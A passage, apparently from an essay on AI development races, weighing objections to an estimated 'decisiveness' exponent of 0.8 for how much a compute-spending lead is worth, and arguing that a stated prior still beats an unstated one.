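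AI may also have no stable exponent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology becomes better understood, and AI that does research could change what money buys mid-race. The formula itself is doubtful at a spending ratio of 10:1, which hardly any of the data reach. Averaging the five domains can't fix these problems if all five differ from AI in the same way, and one such difference is that the winner's product doesn't speed up its next attempt in any of them.

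These objections rule out treating 0.8 as a measurement. They are less convincing as a reason to have no prior, because anyone who decides how much a lead in compute is worth has to assume some value of r, and an unstated value is harder to criticize. Even a wide range can also show that some assumptions are extreme. For example, an infinite exponent lies far outside all three ranges in the table, while the exponent of about 0.44 implied by Gan's model lies inside them.
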